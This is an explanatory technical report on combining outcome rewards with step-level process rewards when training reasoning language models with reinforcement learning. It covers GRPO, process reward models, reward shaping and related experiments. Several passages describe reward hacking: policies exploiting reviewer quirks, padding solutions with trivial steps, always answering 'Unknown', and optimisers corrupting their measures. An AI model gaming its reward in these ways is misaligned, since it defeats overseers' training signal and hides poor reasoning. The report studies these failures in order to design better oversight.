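# Mixed Rewards That Score Only Selected Reasoning Steps

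## Outcome rewards, step rewards and the reason for mixing them

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, attempts a task many times. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this method on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A complete attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, is called a trajectory, and each line or paragraph in it is a step.

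An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, while a step reward is given for a single intermediate step. Many training schemes use both, and some of those score only selected steps and rely on the outcome reward for the rest.

### One problem, three trajectories

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), uses this example problem: a fraction equals 2/5, and tripling its numerator and then subtracting 7 gives its denominator. What is the numerator? A sound solution takes five steps.

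1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiply: 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. Expand: 5x = 6x − 14.
5. So x = 14.

Suppose the policy also produces two faulty trajectories. In the lucky one, step 4 reads 5x = 6x + 14, and a second sign error in step 5 brings the answer back to 14. In the near miss, step 4 reads 5x = 6x − 7, and step 5 correctly derives x = 7 from it.

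| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lucky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward comes from a verifier, here a program that compares the answer with 14. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. It defines the process reward as the sum r₁ + r₂ + … of the step rewards, each of which depends on the problem and the steps so far. The outcome reward is the same for the sound trajectory and the lucky one, and it is 0 for the near miss despite three good steps. The zeros in the last step column follow a convention. After a mistake, "correct" is ambiguous (the near miss's step 5 follows from step 4 but is false), so researchers usually mark every step after the first error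 as wrong or stop marking there.

Models do produce lucky trajectories, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained models on grade-school word problems. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. A model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. The team also compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitation-trained model. But among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found reasoning mistakes in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and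 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's.

### Process reward models and their labels

Training needs far more step scores than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to provide them. The PRM takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a score for the latest step. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone or anything that scores steps, such as a person, a PRM or a proof checker.

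The name PRM covers two kinds of model trained on different labels, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. One kind of label means "this step is correct". Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of these from human labellers, on 75,000 solutions. The other means "trajectories continued from here often succeed". Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated such labels without human graders. A language model finishes the solution several times from the step in question, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

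If six of eight continuations from step 3 of the fraction problem end in 14, the step's soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1. If only one of eight continuations from step 4 of the lucky trajectory ends in 14, that step's soft label is 0.125, but its hard label is still 1. A PRM trained on hard labels therefore learns to score the sign error in that step as good.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples got an average F1 score (a combined measure of success on solutions with and without errors) of 56.5, while the one trained on 860,000 samples with continuation labels got 40.1. When the same PRMs had to pick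 the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer alone, the PRM trained on continuation labels did slightly better, with 65.9% against 64.9%. In these tests, the better choice of labels depended on whether the goal was to find wrong steps or to pick correct answers.

The choice between correctness labels and success labels matters more when a step is unlike those the labeller knows or was trained on. Labellers must understand a step to judge whether it is correct, but a success label requires only a model that can continue from it. A success label can therefore reward a good step that no labeller understands, but also a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer.

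### The group average in GRPO

Most of the schemes below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO's central idea is to judge each trajectory against the others sampled for the same prompt.

Let the policy attempt the fraction problem eight times, and let two trajectories end in 14. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, says how hard training pushes that trajectory up or down:

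- right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every word of a trajectory receives the same advantage. If the two right answers came from the sound and the lucky trajectory, training reinforces the lucky one's two sign errors as much as the correct algebra. It also penalizes the near miss's three good steps as much as its bad one.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the trajectories it generated. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time produces a silent group of eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset.

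*DeepSeekMath* also defined a version of GRPO with step rewards. The reviewer scores every step of every trajectory in the group, the algorithm normalises all those scores together, and each step's advantage is the sum of its own normalised score and those of all the steps after it. Take a group that holds only the sound and the lucky trajectory. Both outcome rewards are 1, so the outcome version is silent. The step version has ten scores, eight 1s and two 0s, with average 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. A good step therefore counts +0.5 and a bad one −2, and the advantages come out like this:

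| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.5 | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Lucky | −2.5 | −3 | −3.5 | −4 | −2 |

Training now has a signal, which is strongest at the first sign error, but it is cruder than the term "step reward" suggests. Steps 2 and 3 are correct and identical in the two trajectories, yet their advantages add up to −1 and −2 because each step's advantage also includes the rewards for later steps.

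### The oversight case for step rewards

Step rewards seem to teach faster and more cleanly, but their advocates in AI safety had a further reason for using them, which Stuhlmüller and Byun gave in 2022 in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part. At the other, the system optimises whatever produces good final results.

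They give two arguments for the supervised end. First, for some of the most important tasks, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions, nobody could collect outcomes in time to train on them. People already handle this sort of work by trusting the process. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to unfold correctly because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Second, where outcome measures do exist, they are only proxies for what people want, and a capable enough optimiser will eventually raise them by whatever route is easiest, including corrupting sensors or institutions. Training without outcome rewards avoids this problem because the optimiser has no outcome measure to raise.

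Uesato and colleagues made the second point more precise. When a reviewer judges each action on its own, an action earns nothing extra for swaying the reviewer's later opinions. This protection depends on keeping later rewards from counting toward earlier steps. The training method MONA does this, but the GRPO arithmetic above lets later rewards count toward earlier steps.

Safer methods often reduce performance, an effect that safety researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) reported that step supervision had a negative tax, meaning that it improved performance, "at least in the math domain". Lightman and colleagues had compared two reward models, one trained on step labels and one on final answers. A fixed language model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each reward model selected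 the one it scored highest. The step-trained model's selections were correct 78.2% of the time, and it outperformed the outcome-trained model at every number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison on a small scale with identical data, and the step-trained model again did better.

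The team measured how well a reward model picks among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them. They found that step labels make the reward model better at picking, but did not test what happens to a policy trained with it over a long run. Wang and colleagues did run such training, with success labels and a model of 7 billion parameters. Step rewards raised its score on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, a modest improvement over the 81.8% it reached with rewards from an outcome-trained model.

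The field then largely moved away from PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) obtained strong reasoning from large-scale reinforcement learning in which fixed rules, rather than a learned judge, scored the reasoning tasks. Its developers had tried PRMs early on and given them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether one was correct, and they concluded that a learned step reward leads to reward hacking, where the policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that when a PRM is the main reward, a policy can exploit the PRM's systematic quirks without reasoning any better.

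### The ceiling objection

A better reviewer would reduce reward hacking but would do less to address another objection, which Steven Byrnes raised in 2023 in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Byrnes considered an AI that proposes actions in the world and a person who audits a small share of them before anyone carries them out. His argument also applies to reasoning steps.

1. A policy that earns reward only through approval learns to propose the step that will look best to the reviewer.
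2. The reviewer judges the step in advance, by reasons the reviewer can follow.
3. Some of the best steps are good for reasons the reviewer cannot follow.
4. Such a step scores no better than a mediocre one, and if it looks like a blunder it scores worse.
5. So the policy will not learn to take it, and the reviewer's understanding sets a ceiling on what the policy can do.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using the program's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. AlphaGo had started from human games and then improved by playing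 itself, with training reinforcing what won. If those commentators had been scoring it move by move, they would have marked move 37 down.

The example makes the third premise hard to deny, but it shows less about how often such steps occur outside Go. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and a program can play any number of practice games. No such verdict is available in long-range forecasting, one of the tasks Stuhlmüller and Byun cared about most, so a policy left to find a step like move 37 on its own would have nothing to learn it from.

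Defenders of step rewards usually dispute the second premise. Judging a step can be much easier than inventing it. A student who could never have set up the fraction problem can still substitute 14 and see that 14/35 is 2/5. A policy that searches thousands of candidate steps for the one the reviewer likes best can find steps the reviewer would never have thought of, whereas one that only imitates the reviewer cannot exceed the reviewer's ability. Reviewers can also have help. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to give human supervisors AI tools for judging steps, and Uesato and colleagues thought step supervision would need similar help to stay competitive.

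Byrnes answers that it isn't enough for a reviewer to be able to confirm that a step is good. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The idea may be excellent, but the reviewer has to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar-looking proposals as the one that moves the project forward, which may take most of the knowledge that went into the design. Byrnes grants that slow, thorough, AI-assisted audits shrink the problem, and that for the systems of 2023 the alignment tax might be zero or even negative. His objection is compatible with OpenAI's result because it is a prediction about policies that know more than their reviewers.

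Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a step is acceptable with whether it helps. Lightman's labellers had to judge both, since a step earned the top mark only if it was correct and made progress towards the solution. The reply about easy checking is strong for the first question but weak for the second. Any beginner could have confirmed that move 37 was legal, but the professionals didn't see how it was useful.

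### Mixing the two

An outcome reward measures usefulness without anyone having to understand it. This suggests that the reviewer could judge what is acceptable, with results used to determine what works. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall somewhere between supervising steps and rewarding outcomes, and sketched three examples. A search engine could follow a human-designed procedure for judging pages and use visitors' ratings only to set the weights of a few factors. A question-answering system could learn every stage from human demonstrations except writing search queries, which it would learn from people's ratings of the final answers. A business adviser could imitate actions that people chose in advance for good reasons, and use predicted long-term results only to choose among several that "all look similarly good in foresight".

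The adviser is the most cautious of the three. Results are used only to choose among actions the reviewer has already approved, so a harmful action is never considered, however high its predicted returns. Move 37 would also be excluded, because it looked like an error beforehand. This kind of mixture helps the policy choose better among familiar options but doesn't raise the best performance it can reach.

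To raise the ceiling, the reviewer has to leave some steps unscored and rely on the outcome reward for them. Selective mixtures use a rule to decide which steps receive a step reward. The rule can be based on the needs of training. For example, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that adds a reward for good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. The rule can also be based on the reviewer's confidence, so that steps the reviewer cannot judge go unscored, or on the stakes, so that the reviewer scores only steps that bear on safety.

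Any such rule has to trade off two errors. The reviewer can reject a sound step because it is unfamiliar, and the policy then unlearns a method that worked. Or the reviewer can miss an unsound step or never score it, and the policy learns to repeat it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, both errors became more common as problems got harder. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on human labels accepted 95% of the flawless solutions and found the first mistake in 53% of the flawed ones. On olympiad-level problems, which are much harder than the competition mathematics it was trained on, it accepted 86% of the flawless solutions and found the first mistake in 30% of the flawed ones.

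Scoring fewer steps reduces false alarms but misses more mistakes. How many of those mistakes training corrects depends on the verifier. If a selection rule skips step 4 of the near miss, the verifier still rejects its wrong answer. But if the rule skips steps 4 and 5 of the lucky trajectory, the mistakes there go unpenalized because the verifier accepts the answer, 14.

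## How a step reward and an outcome reward are combined

The harm from a mistaken step score depends on how the score is combined with the outcome reward. Most schemes use a weighted sum or a product. Potential-based shaping is an older alternative that adds step rewards without changing which policy is best.

### The weighted sum

The simplest formula gives each trajectory the reward

R = (1 − λ) · outcome + λ · (average step score)

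where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the steps. At λ = 0 only the final answer counts, and at λ = 1 only the reviewer's opinion does.

Suppose a reviewer scores each step of three five-step solutions to the same problem. The familiar solution is correct, and the reviewer gives every step 0.9. The unfamiliar solution is also correct, but the reviewer doesn't recognise two of its steps and gives them 0.1, while giving the other three 0.9. The plausible solution reaches a wrong answer, but all its steps look fine, so the reviewer gives each one 0.9.

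| Solution | Outcome | Average step score | R at λ = 0.3 | R at λ = 0.5 | R at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar, correct | 1 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Plausible, wrong | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The unfamiliar correct solution earns 1 − 0.42λ and the plausible wrong one earns 0.9λ. The two rewards are equal at λ = 1/1.32, or about 0.76, and above that weight the wrong solution earns more. In general, a correct solution earns more than a wrong one as long as λ is below 1/(1 + d), where d is the wrong solution's average step score minus the correct one's. Scores run from 0 to 1, so d is at most 1, and any correct solution earns more than any wrong one when λ is below 0.5.

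A low weight λ keeps wrong answers from outscoring correct ones, but familiar methods can still outscore unfamiliar ones. The familiar solution scores 0.32λ higher than the unfamiliar one for any λ above zero.

A selection rule could leave the two unfamiliar steps unscored. The result then depends on the default value, the reward given to an unscored step. At λ = 0.8, leaving the two steps out of the average raises the average to 0.9 and the reward to 0.92, equal to the familiar solution's. Counting them as zero lowers the average to 0.54 and the reward to 0.63, which is below both the 0.66 the solution earned from a reviewer who disliked both steps and the wrong solution's 0.72. Any default above 0.275 would move the unfamiliar solution back above the wrong one, but the default also creates an incentive for the policy to produce or avoid unscored steps.

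Leaving out low-scored steps can also raise the reward of a flawed solution. The lucky trajectory in the fraction problem also had a right answer, three good steps and two bad ones. A competent reviewer might give the good steps 0.9 and the bad ones 0.1, exactly the scores of the unfamiliar solution. No choice of λ or default value can then distinguish the two, and a rule that raises the unfamiliar solution to 0.92 by skipping its low-scored steps also raises the lucky one to 0.92. Separating them requires a reviewer who knows more about the steps.

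### Small weights and padded solutions

Under GRPO, choosing a small λ often fails to limit the effect of the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose all eight trajectories sampled for a problem are correct, seven of them familiar and one unfamiliar. The outcome rewards tie, so the total rewards differ only by the gap of 0.32λ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels. Each familiar solution gets an advantage of +0.38 and the unfamiliar one gets −2.65, whether λ is 0.8 or 0.01. Training pushes against an unfamiliar method more strongly when it is rarer within such a group.

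Wrong answers in the group restore some protection for the unfamiliar solution. In a group with one solution of each type, its advantage is +0.55 at λ = 0.3, but −0.95 at λ = 0.8, about twice as negative as the wrong solution's −0.44.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies the general case of combining a main reward with an auxiliary one under GRPO. In its experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over training, but not the end result. Its mathematical model helps explain why the weights are hard to tune. The largest safe auxiliary weight varies by prompt and is zero for some, so no positive weight is safe for every prompt. The end result also depended on the starting policy. With the auxiliary weight at a fifth of the main one, the same training settled on the intended behaviour from one starting policy and on a different behaviour from another.

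Averaging also lets the policy raise its reward by padding. If it adds five trivial steps that score 0.9 each to the unfamiliar solution, the average rises from 0.58 to 0.74 with no improvement in the reasoning. Adding up the step scores instead rewards length directly, a problem that *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out for repeated per-step bonuses in general.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared training methods on mathematical models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One method added averaged PRM scores to the outcome reward, and the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions because the padding raised the average. Its outputs became much less varied, and its accuracy fell below that of a policy trained on outcomes alone. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by centring the step scores according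 to outcome, so that wrong answers gain no net bonus from them. Without the centring, the policy drifted towards wordy reasoning that the PRM scored highly, and both accuracy and efficiency got worse.

### The product form

If the two rewards are multiplied, a wrong answer gets no reward, however well its steps score. With R = outcome × (average step score), the familiar solution gets 0.90, the unfamiliar one 0.58 and the plausible wrong one 0.

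In practice, mixed rewards usually include some reward for the answer itself. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a wrong answer 0 and a right answer 0.2, plus 0.8 if the whole chain of reasoning matches the reference. A correct solution that uses different reasoning therefore gets a fifth of the full reward.

Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, use a softer version. Their paper introduces CRYSTAL, a benchmark of questions about images, each with reference reasoning steps. In their reward, F is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the policy's steps match the reference:

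- right answer: 0.65 + 0.35 · F
- wrong answer: 0.3 · 0.35 · F

Using the average step scores from the example in place of F gives the familiar solution a reward of 0.97, the unfamiliar one 0.85 and the wrong one 0.09. The lowest possible reward for a right answer is 0.65, far above the 0.105 maximum for a wrong one.

The strict product discards the reviewer's step scores for failed attempts. If all eight answers are wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the group provides no training signal, even if some attempts went wrong only in the last line. The loss is more serious for oversight, since a failed attempt that included a harmful step gets the same zero as one with an arithmetic slip. Barrios and Jin's factor of 0.3 keeps some of this information. When every answer in a group is wrong, the factor cancels under GRPO, as λ did, so the step scores have their full effect. A gate, which switches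 step rewards on or off according to the outcomes, is similar to the product form.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the steps so far, and Φ can be an estimate of how promising they look. Each step then earns an extra

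γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Training on reasoning often sets it to 1.

With γ = 1, each step receives the change in potential it causes. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state. Otherwise, a policy could gain reward by finishing in a state that only looks promising. With that condition, every attempt at a problem receives the same total, −Φ(start).

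The fraction problem shows the effect. Let Φ be the share of continuations that reach 14, and suppose it is 0.25 before the first step, then 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75 after steps 1 to 3. The sound trajectory's step 4 raises it to 0.875, and the lucky trajectory's sign error drops it to 0.125. The extra rewards are:

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total | Total with outcome reward |
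|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.875 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lucky | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.625 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The lucky trajectory loses reward as soon as it makes its mistake, which helps the learner locate the error. But it loses much less than the sound trajectory at step 5, so the two end with the same total reward. Because both reached 14, no potential of this form can make training prefer the sound route in the end.

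Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes something more about the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, describes an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for progress, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap. If the bonus comes from a potential, the agent loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gains riding back, so circling adds no reward.

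The theorem shows that a step reward derived from a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the reviewer's estimates are wrong. This suits a step reward meant only to speed up learning. A reviewer who underrates an unfamiliar method does not change how it ranks against other methods, although low potentials may still steer a finite training run away from it before the policy has tried it often enough. A step reward meant for oversight must be able to change the best policy. If the highest-scoring route to the answer involves deception or faulty reasoning, the step reward must bring its score below that of a sound route. Such a reward can also bring a sound method's score below that of a worse one if the reviewer misjudges it.

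The guarantee is harder to keep in modern training. When GRPO gives each trajectory a single advantage, an exact shaping term with γ = 1 has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every reward in the group and subtracting the average removes it. Shaping can help only if training assigns credit step by step, but normalising the scores then keeps the shaping terms from cancelling exactly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists reward normalisation among the features of current systems under which the classical guarantees must still hold.

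Developers of language models therefore tend to use a difference of potentials as a step reward without claiming that the theorem's guarantee applies. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call according to whether the model's provisional answer improves after it. This reward is a difference of potentials, but the paper treats the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole training process. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), on training with a proof checker, takes a similar position. Its ideal potential rises along error-free steps, collapses at the first error and stays flat afterwards. Computing this potential would require knowing the true value of each state, so the paper uses it only as a model of what a good step signal should look like.

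### Experiments on the weight

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied λ in the weighted sum while keeping the other training settings fixed. They used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A program gave a score of 1 to each step whose calculation matched the reference solution and 0 to the others, and penalised solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. *SCRIBE* (2026) ran a similar comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model and included MATH500, a set of competition problems, among its tests.

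| Weight on steps | GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B model (%) | MATH500 accuracy, 4B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.75 | – |
| 0.1 | 49.30 | 92.1 |
| 0.3 | – | 95.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.40 | 91.0 |
| 0.7 | – | 82.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.10 | – |
| 1 | 63.73 | – |

The small model did best with step rewards alone, while the larger one did best at a weight of 0.3 and worst at 0.7. On AIME25, a harder mathematics exam, the larger model's score fell from 63.3% at 0.3 to 33.4% at 0.7. The models, tasks and step scores all differ, so the cause is unclear, but the results give little reason to expect a weight that works well in one setting to work well in another.

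Part of the small model's result may come from how the program scored its steps. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer, so a reward for matching calculations already gives some credit for a correct answer. The dip at 0.1 is harder to explain. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards gave conflicting signals, but they report only one accuracy figure for each mixture, and variation between training runs could explain some of the gap.

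The most accurate model, trained on step rewards alone, also had the worst reasoning. On 45 of the test questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, without contradictions or unsupported jumps, compared with 40% for outcome rewards alone, 60% for the mixture with λ = 0.9, and 56% for the untrained model. The sample is small, but 10 sound solutions against 27 for the mixture is a large difference. The steps-only model wrote long solutions that wandered and contradicted themselves, even though its reward covered only the steps. The program checked each calculation separately and did not check whether the calculations fitted together.

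Outcome rewards can also improve accuracy while making reasoning less faithful. *GRACE* (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied texts and had other models judge whether each reasoning step was faithful to the text. Training with the answer reward alone improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a PRM trained to detect unfaithful steps improved both.

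Zhu and colleagues varied the weight on reasoning in their product reward from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They used a model of 107 million parameters, trained from scratch on invented stories about who owns, lends, breaks or sells an object. In some tasks the model followed events forward to their result, and in others it worked backward to a missing event. At a weight of 0, training made the model worse at the backward tasks. A weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this, which fits the GRPO arithmetic, since a small weight acts much like a large one among right answers. The forward tasks improved most at 0.8.

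The test counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the full chain of reasoning matched the reference. The decline under pure outcome reward may therefore partly reflect correct answers whose reasoning was different or badly formatted. Valid new methods would also count as failures, so the sweep cannot show whether step rewards suppress them. Each setting had only one training run.

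Barrios and Jin compared their product reward with a weighted sum on a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images as input. The match score in the table is F, measured on CRYSTAL.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Match with reference steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.85 | 0.480 |
| Answer reward only | 44.30 | 0.429 |
| Weighted sum | 44.92 | 0.426 |
| Product form | 41.40 | 0.633 |
| Product form with curriculum | 47.52 | 0.633 |

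The product form improved the match considerably, but on its own it gave lower accuracy than rewarding only answers. The best accuracy came from a curriculum that began with format and answer rewards, then added the product reward and moved from short reasoning chains to long ones. The comparison with the weighted sum is also uneven. Training with the sum broke down numerically by step 1,500, as did training on answers alone, so the table compares the best checkpoints from failed runs with those from runs that stayed stable through 2,800 steps.

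Barrios and Jin varied the weights within the product form and found a point beyond which more weight on steps did not help. Raising the step weight from 0.30 to 0.80, and lowering the answer bonus correspondingly, cut accuracy on held-out questions from 82.6% to 74.8% and slightly lowered the match score, from 0.731 to 0.721.

A program computes the match score by comparing the policy's steps with reference steps for similarity of wording or meaning. Four other models wrote the candidate steps for the references, and Barrios and Jin acknowledge that the references may not include every valid path. A correct solution that takes an unlisted path loses reward during training and marks in the evaluation, so a rising match score could reflect better reasoning or just closer conformity to the references. As the match score rose, the share of matched steps in the right order fell from 0.723 to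 0.626.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, found no step reward that helped. They trained three models, of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on linear equations disguised as restaurant prices and on chains of logical implications. Half the problems had no answer, which the models were supposed to recognise. The team split the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They scored the steps using a language model, matches with intermediate values, and the policy's own uncertainty. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer either separately or in a weighted mixture. No version gave any model a useful learning signal on either set of problems, and a score that seemed plausible for equations did not carry over to logic.

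Liu and colleagues describe these attempts in a short appendix without figures, so the result is only weak evidence about any particular weight. The main experiments suggest one reason for the failure. On the price problems, GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three models to always answer "Unknown", which is right for exactly half the questions. When the team instead placed one correct worked solution in every group, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3%. Its own attempts had contained too few good solutions for training to reinforce, and changing the weights used to score those attempts could not add more.

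## Scoring steps only where training needs a signal

Outcome rewards give a policy no signal when it fails every attempt at a problem, and they don't show which steps mattered when it succeeds. Step scores can fill both gaps, but they also add the reviewer's mistakes to the reward. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome-based models at choosing among finished solutions. Their advantage is less clear when they supply the reward during training. Several methods therefore use step scores only where the outcome reward is uninformative. These methods aim to speed up learning, but their rules for when to use step scores also determine which solutions the reviewer sees.

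### A gate that opens when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* handles each problem as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts and the verifier marks each one right or wrong.
2. If some are right and some wrong, training uses the ordinary GRPO advantages and ignores the PRM.
3. If all are right, the gate stays shut and the group is silent.
4. If all are wrong, the PRM scores every step. Each step's value, c, is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt.
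5. The algorithm normalises the c values across the group to get each step's advantage.

For example, suppose a group has two failed attempts at the fraction problem, and each step scores 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The near miss goes wrong at step 4 and the other attempt at step 2. The average c is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.

| Attempt | Value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
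|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | advantage | +2.29 | +1.29 | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Early error | c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early error | advantage | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Outcome rewards alone would have given this group no training signal. With the gate open, training reinforces the near miss's three good steps and makes the errors in both attempts less likely.

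*DeepSeekMath* normalised the step scores before adding them up, whereas VeriGate adds them first. The order matters because raw PRM scores are never negative, so early steps and long attempts tend to get larger sums. The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if every c in a group is shifted or scaled by the same amount, which prevents one kind of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover padding, because an extra well-scored step raises c only for the steps before it.

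The gate opens often, because before training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. On hard datasets, the supposed fallback would therefore supply most of the training signal.

The table shows accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with their unweighted average in the last column. "PRM product" replaces the outcome reward with the product of the step scores. Dr. GRPO is a corrected version of GRPO that uses no PRM.

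| Training | AIME | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B policy** | | | | | | | |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 3.3 | 15.7 | 71.8 | 44.4 | 8.8 | 15.5 | 26.6 |
| PRM product, no gate | 0.0 | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| PRM product, gated | 0.0 | 25.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 | 8.8 | 15.5 | 26.7 |
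| VeriGate, no gate | 3.3 | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate, no summing | 0.0 | 21.7 | 70.9 | 38.4 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 0.0 | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| **7B policy** | | | | | | | |
| GRPO | 6.7 | 42.2 | 92.3 | 61.7 | 18.4 | 30.7 | 42.0 |
| PRM product, no gate | 3.3 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 | 30.7 | 40.9 |
| VeriGate | 10.0 | 45.8 | 92.3 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 31.0 | 43.6 |

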